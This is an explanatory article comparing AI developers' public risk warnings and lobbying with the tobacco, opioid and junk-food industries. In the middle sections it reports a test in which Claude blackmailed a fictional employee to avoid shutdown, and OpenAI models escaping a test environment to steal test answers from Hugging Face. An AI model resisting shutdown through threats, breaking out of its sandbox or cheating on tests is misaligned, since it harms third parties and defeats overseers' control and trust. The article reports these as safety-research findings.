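# AI Developers Compared with the Tobacco, Drug and Food Industries: Public Warnings and Private Lobbying

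## The comparison and the industries behind it

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry compare it with the makers of cigarettes, opioid painkillers and junk food. The comparison is about companies that know or admit that their products do harm while working to stop, weaken or shape the laws meant to limit that harm. One of the AI industry's best-known executives has also drawn the comparison. In November 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI companies that kept silent about the dangers of their products could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and neither spoke about them nor prevented them.

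Amodei offered this as a reason for speaking out. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had at the time passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their products for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He had been warning about what the industry might become, but by September 2026 he was accusing it of past dishonesty. "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, he said in another interview with the network, and CBS News used the quotation in the headline of *Anthropic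 CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Critics use the same history against companies like his. A month before the *60 Minutes* interview, Jones and Sunderland (2025), of the Washington political reform group Issue One, argued in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* that technology companies had copied older industries' methods of shaping opinion, deflecting blame and capturing regulators. Most of their evidence comes from Google and Meta, and much of it from search and social media, so it bears only indirectly on a company such as Anthropic, which has neither business. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, criticizes AI companies directly. She sees no reason to think they differ from earlier firms that lied to sell products, and much reason to think they knowingly mislead the public.

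Other critics make the same charge without comparing AI developers to older industries. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed an open letter warning of cyberattacks. The consumer group Public Citizen replied in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that the signatories were meanwhile fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards. It called the hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting", as Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

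### Tobacco, opioids and food marketed to children

Cigarettes deliver nicotine, an addictive drug, in smoke that causes cancer, heart disease and lung disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attributes more than 480,000 a year to smoking in the United States. An Associated Press history in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette*, links cigarettes to tens of millions of American deaths over the decades. The scientific case dates from 1950, when Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll found far more smoking among lung cancer patients in London hospitals than among people without the disease. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.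 The main legal settlement came 34 years later, and Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*, a short history on a blog, attributes it to a change of legal theory. Companies could defeat individual smokers in court by arguing that each had chosen the risk. From 1994, beginning with Mississippi, states sued for what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years, restrict marketing to minors and close the organisations through which they had spread doubt about the science. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009.

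Opioids are painkillers related to morphine. They are useful after surgery or in terminal illness, but they are addictive. American doctors began prescribing them far more widely for long-lasting pain in the 1990s. The best-known brand, OxyContin, went on sale in 1996 and was made by Purdue Pharma, which the Sackler family owned. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by understating its risk of addiction and abuse. The CDC counts roughly 806,000 US deaths from opioid overdose between 1999 and 2023, but this includes deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl, so they cannot all be attributed to prescriptions. Joseph Rannazzisi, a former official of the Drug Enforcement Administration, accused the wholesalers Cardinal Health, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen of knowingly supplying bad pharmacies and doctors' offices, as Fortune (2017) reported. Together the three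 held almost 90 per cent of their market. The companies were held to account mostly through lawsuits. Every state was suing Purdue by the time of Heart of the Matter's *Patrick Radden Keefe*, a podcast interview with a writer who has documented the Sackler family's history. The three wholesalers agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion, and in 2025 a court approved a Purdue settlement worth about $7.4 billion. Some states and towns still complain of too little accountability and transparency, according to PBS News Hour's *What the Sackler family knew about OxyContin's abuse risks*.

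The product at issue is harder to define for food, since everyone has to eat. The dispute is over food and drink high in sugar, salt or fat, such as sweetened cereals, soft drinks and fast food, and especially over advertising them to children. The WHO estimated that 390 million people aged 5 to 19 were overweight in 2022, of whom 160 million had obesity, and the CDC puts obesity among American children and adolescents at about one in five. Obesity raises the risk of type 2 diabetes and heart disease, but it has many causes, and no study has linked it to food marketing as firmly as Hill and Doll linked lung cancer to smoking. The closest is a 2006 review by the US Institute of Medicine, which found strong evidence that television advertising influences what children aged 2 to 11 prefer and ask their parents to buy, but too little evidence to say whether it makes them fat. Chile restricted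 the marketing of such products to children in 2016. In January 2026 the United Kingdom barred television advertisements for less healthy food before nine in the evening, and paid online advertisements for it at any hour. The United States has no comparable federal law and relies largely on companies' own pledges.

### How the comparison reached AI

*The Perils of Ignoring History* (Brownell and Warner, 2009), published in the health policy journal *Milbank Quarterly*, extended the study of tobacco industry tactics to food companies. Kelly Brownell directed a centre for food policy and obesity at Yale, and Kenneth Warner was an economist who had long studied tobacco. The paper opened with a 1954 newspaper advertisement in which the tobacco industry declared the public's health its concern above all others, then compared the industry's conduct over the following decades with that of food companies.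 It described the tobacco industry's "playbook" of standard tactics: stressing personal responsibility, paying for research that creates doubt, promising self-regulation, lobbying against government action and denying that it marketed to children.

Their charges against the food companies were narrower. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Food industry accused of big tobacco-style tactics* (2009), they accused the companies of framing obesity as a matter of personal responsibility, talking about exercise more than diet, funding favourable studies and attacking unfavourable ones. In response to the appeal to personal choice, which fits well with American values, the paper argued that some of the most significant advances in health came from measures that put the welfare of the whole population ahead of particular freedoms. In an interview reported by Grist (2009), Brownell also named intensive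 marketing to children and adolescents as a shared tactic.

Brownell and Warner granted that food is obviously different from tobacco and that the two industries differ in important ways. But "the world cannot afford a repeat of the tobacco history," they argued, and they recommended steps the food industry could still take to avoid one. Sixteen years later, Amodei used the comparison in much the same way, to advise an industry that still has time to behave differently. Many later critics have used it to pass judgment on the industry instead.

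Tim Kendall extended the tobacco comparison to social media and shifted its focus to product design. Kendall had been Facebook's first director of monetization, responsible for working out how the company would make money. On 24 September 2020 he appeared before a House of Representatives subcommittee at a hearing on social media and extremism. His *Testimony for the Record for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2020) is best known for the line "We took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook." Kendall said that tobacco companies added sugar and menthol to cigarettes so that smokers could hold the smoke in their lungs for longer, and he likened this to Facebook adding status updates, photo tagging and likes to what had been a simple directory. He also compared the ammonia that tobacco companies added to speed nicotine to the brain with Facebook's ability to put inflammatory content in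 front of the right person at the right time.

Near the end of his remarks, Kendall turned to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields internet companies from liability for what other people post on their services. He said he could not imagine where the country would be if it had never held tobacco companies accountable. He did not mention Facebook's lobbyists.

A year later, on 5 October 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had disclosed many internal documents, made the comparison before a Senate subcommittee. So did its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had sued tobacco companies in the 1990s. Glantz (2021), who had studied the tobacco industry's internal papers for 27 years, watched the whole hearing and agreed with them in *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco*. One of his reasons was that Facebook knew its growth depended on children but denied recruiting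 them. This is a third kind of charge, that what a company tells people differs from what it knows, and it is the closest to Amodei's.

The comparison spread from social media to AI partly through companies in both businesses, such as Google and Meta, and partly through the courts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 lawyers were using the same approach against AI chatbots as they had against social media, and that the companies had fewer defences because courts had rejected the use of Section 230 to protect chatbots.

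Jones and Sunderland quote Kendall's sentence at the start of their article as an admission that technology companies copied tobacco in "politics and power", but his testimony was about making Facebook addictive. "Like Big Tobacco" can mean that a company built a product to hook its users, concealed a danger, or campaigned against regulation, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### AI developers and the harms at issue

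AI developers train and sell large AI models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The leading American developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI. The other three are older, diversified companies whose lobbyists also work on many other issues. Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI before he and six colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a safer approach.

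Anthropic has kept growing despite its warnings. In November 2025, about 300,000 businesses used Claude, according to CBS News, and investors valued the company at $183 billion. Less than a year later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion.

The debate concerns two kinds of harm. A catastrophic risk is a possible future disaster from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or a loss of human control over the systems. A present harm is damage that people attribute to AI products already in use, such as discrimination, fraud or injury to vulnerable users. Rogelberg reports that Amodei places bias and misinformation in the present, followed by dangerous information that draws on better knowledge of science and engineering, and finally systems autonomous enough to shut humans out.

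The evidence for present harms looks quite different from the evidence for catastrophic risks. Present harms have led to lawsuits. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has settled claims against it. The evidence for catastrophic risks consists mostly of tests and forecasts. Logan Graham leads an Anthropic team that checks each new Claude model for, among other things, its ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He points out that a model able to help with a biological weapon can usually help with vaccines too, so the same finding is both a warning and a selling point.

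Another Anthropic experiment put Claude in charge of the email account of a fictional company. The emails revealed that Claude was about to be shut down, and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped after the company made changes. The people in the scenario were fictional and nobody was hurt, so critics can dispute its relevance to real deployments in a way they cannot dispute a death certificate. When critics dismissed Anthropic's approach as "safety theater", Amodei conceded part of the point, replying that some of what the company says "can be verified now" and some "will depend on the future".

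The line between the two categories can move. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a cyberattack, and Quartz reported 30 targets. A year later four non-profit groups sued over dangers that until recently were only forecast. The suit, which Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing advanced systems that spread the means for bioweapons and cyberattacks.

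Cigarette companies hid a present harm that doctors could count, whereas Amodei and his peers warn mostly of catastrophic risk. A company can be frank about a possible future disaster while saying little about customers its product has already injured.

### Three terms, and four conclusions

A voluntary code is a set of promises that companies write and police themselves, without legal penalties. One example is a developer's pledge to test its models before release when no law requires it. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* describes an essay in which Amodei went beyond such codes, calling for mandatory testing by outside parties and for government power to block models that present unacceptable risks.

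Preemption is when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, which are often stricter. It matters in AI because American states have moved faster than Congress. Every state has introduced AI legislation, and by Rogelberg's count 38 have adopted transparency or safety measures. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate later dropped it.

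Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators consistently serve the regulated industry instead of the public. People also use the phrase loosely for attempts to bring this about. When Anthropic disclosed the cyberattack in November 2025 and Senator Chris Murphy voiced alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun claimed that frightening studies would lead legislators to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, which anyone can download and run, so he too was speaking for a commercial interest.

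Readings of the industry's warnings now lie very far apart. The British politician Darren Jones, calling for an international treaty, described a debate that ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" before AI companies sell their shares, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. People who set AI beside tobacco, opioids and food come to one or more of four conclusions:

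- AI developers are repeating the old conduct, misleading the public about their products as cigarette companies did, which is Guest's view.
- AI developers are inverting the old conduct by exaggerating danger where cigarette companies denied it, a charge close to that of Senator Bernie Moreno, who called Amodei's approach "alarmist" in a letter that Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports.
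- Developers that warn of danger openly have set themselves apart from the cigarette and opioid companies, as Amodei's remark implies.
- The warnings are a bid for rules that would favour the companies giving them, as LeCun alleges.

The last two can both be true of one company, since an executive may believe a warning and still prefer the law that costs competitors most.

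## Admitting the danger in public

A company can express concern about its product without conceding that it does any harm, concede the harm after other people have proved it, or warn of harm that has not happened yet. The American cigarette companies expressed concern in 1954, but Philip Morris, the largest of them, did not concede harm until 1999. AI developers mostly warn in advance. Amodei's claim to be unlike the cigarette companies depends on that difference, but his critics think such warnings can serve a company just as well as a late admission of harm.

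### Cigarettes, 1953 to 2000

In December 1953, after the popular press had reported two studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* says the executives met on 14 December and brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day, while PBS's *A Council of War* puts the meeting on the 15th. Hill & Knowlton's memos record that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and describe the link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

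John Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill thought advertising was too obviously self-interested to restore confidence. He and his colleagues also dismissed personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. They wanted to take control of the science, starting with scientists who already doubted the link.

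Tobacco companies bought advertising space to announce research. Brownell and Warner opened their comparison of tobacco and food with one such advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers in January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. Fourteen companies and trade associations signed it. The full text, in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, is more careful than its reputation suggests. The signatories granted that doctors "of professional standing" had carried out the recent experiments on mice, and that nobody should lightly dismiss serious research. They called even the suspicion of a link "a matter of deep concern". But they conceded nothing about cigarettes themselves, writing that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

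They also accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised always to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would oversee the research, led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" and advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. They did not mention that Hill & Knowlton would run the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, a detail reported in TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They also left out their own scientists' doubts, which internal documents later revealed.

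The companies mainly gained time. Smokers who believed that impartial experts were investigating had a reason to keep smoking until the experts reported. Ten years later 42 per cent of Americans smoked, though nobody can say how many of them would have quit without the advertisement.

As late as 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* gives the reasoning of William Campbell, head of Philip Morris USA. He said that coffee contains caffeine and nobody calls coffee drinkers drug addicts, that more than 40 million Americans had stopped smoking, 90 per cent of them without help, and that no one gets drunk on cigarettes. These arguments were about the meaning of "addiction", and they allowed him to deny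 that nicotine was addictive while granting that it contributes to "the pleasures of smoking".

The executives conceded more about manufacturing than about health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994), all acknowledged that blending tobaccos changes nicotine levels and that their companies blended to suit different tastes, but they denied doing it to addict anyone. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard said the data did not convince him that smoking causes death. Under pressure, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research and internal memoranda. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds tried to withhold material he called proprietary and was threatened with a subpoena.

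The denial had a legal purpose. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) quotes an earlier memo in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". Companies had been using the free-choice argument to defeat individual smokers in court. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration was also claiming that it could regulate cigarettes as drugs because nicotine is addictive, so admitting addiction would have helped both the regulator and the plaintiffs.

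Philip Morris then gave way in stages. In October 1997 it told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", and promised to stop debating the point outside court. In October 1999 its new website acknowledged "an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris’ Public Health Admissions* (1999) pointed out on 13 October that the company had nowhere said it agreed with that consensus. A letter sent on the company's behalf to the US securities regulator in February 2000 supported this objection. It said that a shareholder was wrong to read the website as a public admission that cigarettes cause illness.

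The company took another eight months to accept the evidence in its own name, in a notice that The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* describes as quietly posted on the website. That same October, David Davies, one of its vice presidents, told the World Health Organization that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, and added that Philip Morris was proud of its cigarettes. Myers (2000), in *Regarding Philip Morris' Extraordinary Cynicism in Denying Responsibility*, accused the company of admitting the deaths while refusing any responsibility for them.

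By then the admission told customers very little. In September 1999, a month before the website appeared, 92 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, up from 41 per cent in January 1954. The company benefited more. Elias and colleagues found that its leaders expected smokers to have a harder time suing once the company had informed them of the danger. The federal government had sued the industry under a racketeering law a few weeks before the website appeared. Philip Morris argued that it could be liable only if fraud was likely to continue, and that its new website ruled this out.

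The website was also part of an image campaign. California Healthline's *PHILIP MORRIS* describes accompanying television advertisements about the company's charity work, scheduled for the baseball playoffs and other popular programmes. Internally, the company called the campaign PM21. Its stated aim, which *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes from confidential papers, was "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris". The company spent $250 million on advertising to improve its reputation. The website carried some risk, since lawyers for smokers could now quote it against the company. In 2000 a British House of Commons committee examined the whole industry's new positions and concluded, in a passage reprinted in ASH's *Trust Us*, that the companies had tried to undermine the scientific consensus until doing so made them look ridiculous.

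### Purdue's newspaper advertisements

In December 2017, Purdue Pharma, facing many lawsuits over OxyContin, began advertising in national newspapers, Washington publications and the local press of its home state, Connecticut, according to a report summarised in KFF Health News' *Under Fire For Alleged Role It Played In Opioid Crisis*. A few months earlier, attorneys general from 41 states had subpoenaed records from opioid makers.

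Purdue Pharma's open letter from the campaign, *We manufacture prescription opioids*, shows how much a company can say without conceding harm. Purdue wrote that there were too many opioid pills in medicine cabinets. It supported limits on the length of first prescriptions and wanted doctors to check a database before prescribing. It praised its own harder-to-crush tablets and ended, "This is our fight, too." The word "addiction" appears only in the name of a presidential commission and in a footnote, where Purdue grants that such tablets do not prevent it. Elsewhere Purdue calls the problem "abuse". In the Los Angeles Times' *Under siege for promoting opioids, Purdue Pharma now backs efforts to fight* (2018), W. Timothy Coombs, a professor of crisis communications, said this wording put the blame on addicts and traffickers. The letter also left out Purdue's 2007 guilty plea.

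On 19 July 2018, Purdue ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that acknowledged the risks of opioids "even when taken as prescribed". Five days later, the paper carried the same advertisement without those five words. KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Edits Public Service Ad In Washington Post* compared the two versions. Purdue had argued for years that OxyContin was safe when taken as directed and that the deaths came from misuse, so including the phrase amounted to conceding that the drug itself could do harm. Purdue's spokesman would not discuss the edit, but said the risk was well known and spelled out in the warnings that came with prescriptions. Purdue used the phrase again in a later open letter, *We Manufacture Prescription Opioids, and We’ll Continue Our Work*.

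Some of Purdue's help was real. A programme it paid for gave a sheriff's department in rural Ohio about 60 doses of naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and the department used about seven of them to revive people. In February 2018 Purdue also stopped promoting opioids to doctors, when OxyContin still brought in over 82 per cent of its sales. Andrew Kolodny, an opioid policy researcher, thought this would change little, because companies often stop promoting a drug once it has generic competition. Adriane Fugh-Berman, who studies drug marketing, said that if Purdue were sincere, "they would be looking for ways to sell fewer opioids." It is useful to judge AI developers' admissions in the same way, by what the companies give up.

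### Warnings from AI developers

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

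The tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel probably would not have signed such a statement about cigarettes. But the AI executives promised nothing in theirs. They did not explain how extinction might happen or who should prevent it, and they did not mention harm that AI products were already doing.

By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were adding proposals to their warnings. Both were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending work on the most advanced, or "frontier", models, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. "You want the option to be able to take your foot off the gas," said Jack Clark, one of its founders, in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. A few days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist,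 Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

Press reports made OpenAI's forecast sound more definite than it was. The Star reported that the company predicted recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. But Altman and Pachocki wrote in the post, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside human researchers.

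The next warning came from employees as well as executives. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total reached 1,224 a day later and, by Willison's account, 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that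 nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

The signatories acknowledged a "real risk" that AI development would outrun their ability to understand or control it, and they said competition kept every company from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

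Some people who fear AI more than the signatories do found the wording evasive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that an ordinary reader would take it to mean current security failures, while many signatories had in mind the replacement of humanity. Thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let more people sign.

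One such failure had just occurred at OpenAI, which disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI was admitting actual harm, and the victim already knew about it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

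### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harm?

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives' public warnings reverse the tobacco industry's method. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. Cigarette companies, and most industries after them, answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI executives instead talk about existential risk, a danger to the survival of humanity, to make current harm look small and themselves look like the only people able to control their creations. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, always played down the risk of another.

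Much of Kayser-Bril's case rests on timing. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who joined the call observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed largely at problems such as discrimination. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the May statement on extinction, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks it more likely that executives saw the story working and kept telling it than that they conspired.

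The sequence is suggestive, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, drew interest and investment into AI, and fears about where AI was heading followed. The analysis also observes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these threaten their brands. It allows that warnings could distract if they are very abstract, deal only with systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly play down current harm. The 2023 statement meets the first two conditions but not the third. The European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, despite the talk of extinction, and the Act regulates present uses such as hiring.

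Critics had argued for years that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editors were right that one fear crowds out the other, people should worry less about bias or job losses after reading about doomsday. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

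The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. The paper's title slightly overstates these findings, but the evidence is clearly against the idea that frightening people about future catastrophe distracts them from present harms.

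The charge against the companies, however, is mostly about people in power. Members of the public reading five headlines are a poor stand-in for a commissioner with a limited legislative calendar or a foundation choosing what to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this reservation about the experiments and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave out documented harms.

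Legislators and courts do not seem to be paying less attention to present harm in absolute terms. Dozens of American states have passed AI measures, and injured users and state governments have sued AI companies. But some laws now address catastrophic risk specifically. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety jointly appealed to the developers about the danger of a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Kayser-Bril's argument depends on the claim that these legislators and their colleagues would otherwise have spent that effort on discrimination or fraud. No one knows whether they would have, and he does not show it.

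### What the warnings earn and what they cost

Some also suspect that the warnings are aimed at investors, since a company that says its product might slip out of human control implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary filings for a stock market listing in early June 2026, the same month they called for a way to slow down. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, thought the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before the companies sold shares.

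The warnings are older than the listings, although the timing is convenient. OpenAI had been asking since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI capability, and the extinction statement dates from the same year. Anthropic's valuation has soared, so its warnings have not frightened investors off. It is unclear whether the warnings attracted investors, because the company's sales were growing at the same time.

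Some of this candour may have a more mundane legal motive, which Philip Morris's lawyers would have recognised. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks, and investors who have read the warning will find it harder to claim later that they were deceived. The warning does not give the company the same protection against users who say a chatbot has already injured them.

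The companies do not do especially well by Fugh-Berman's standard. The 2023 statement required no sacrifice from its signatories. Anthropic's proposed pause depends on a condition that is unlikely to be met soon, and in June 2026 both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. In September Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Only days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which people in the industry hailed as a leap towards human-level AI.

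Developers have also suffered real setbacks, though these are harder to trace to their warnings. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development and isolated the research model involved. That same summer, the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted on what the models could do. A developer that advertises dangerous capabilities runs the risk that a government will believe it and intervene, which no cigarette company did in 1954.

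The AI companies say none of them can slow down alone, because a less careful rival would take the lead. This is a better excuse than any the cigarette companies had, since an AI developer that stops may not reduce the danger. A cigarette maker that admitted the cancer risk would have lost customers, but its silence did not protect anyone. The AI companies have appealed to the government, which has shown little interest in helping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," because China would not.

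Even so, the argument excuses developers only from steps that rivals could exploit. The state lawmakers urged the developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for the federal government. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, had already noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Accepting outside audits raises no such problem. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states, and said technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

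OpenAI said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that it was working on safeguards governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said of the policy, "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue."

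## What companies knew and how it came out

Selling cigarettes to adults is legal in the United States, and doctors can still prescribe OxyContin. Courts and prosecutors punished the makers mainly for deceiving people about these products. To prove fraud, an accuser generally has to show that a company made a false or misleading statement about something important and meant to deceive. Medical research can show that the statement was false, but showing what the company knew usually takes internal documents or an inside witness. The cigarette companies tightly controlled both for about forty years.

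### How the tobacco papers came out

The first large leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky. The firm was sorting the files of Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company, to prepare the company's defence against smokers' lawsuits. Williams secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In May 1994, copies reached Waxman's subcommittee, the *New York Times* and Stanton Glantz, the researcher who later likened Facebook to the tobacco industry. A few weeks earlier, the seven chief executives had told the subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

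The leaked papers included a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Thomas Sandefur, who ran the company in 1994, was one of the seven executives who swore that nicotine was not addictive. In 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, proposed clearing out reports on biological research as "deadwood" and perhaps shipping them to the parent company in Britain. Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back, but the California courts ruled against it. The University of California, San Francisco, where Glantz worked, put the papers on the internet in July 1995.

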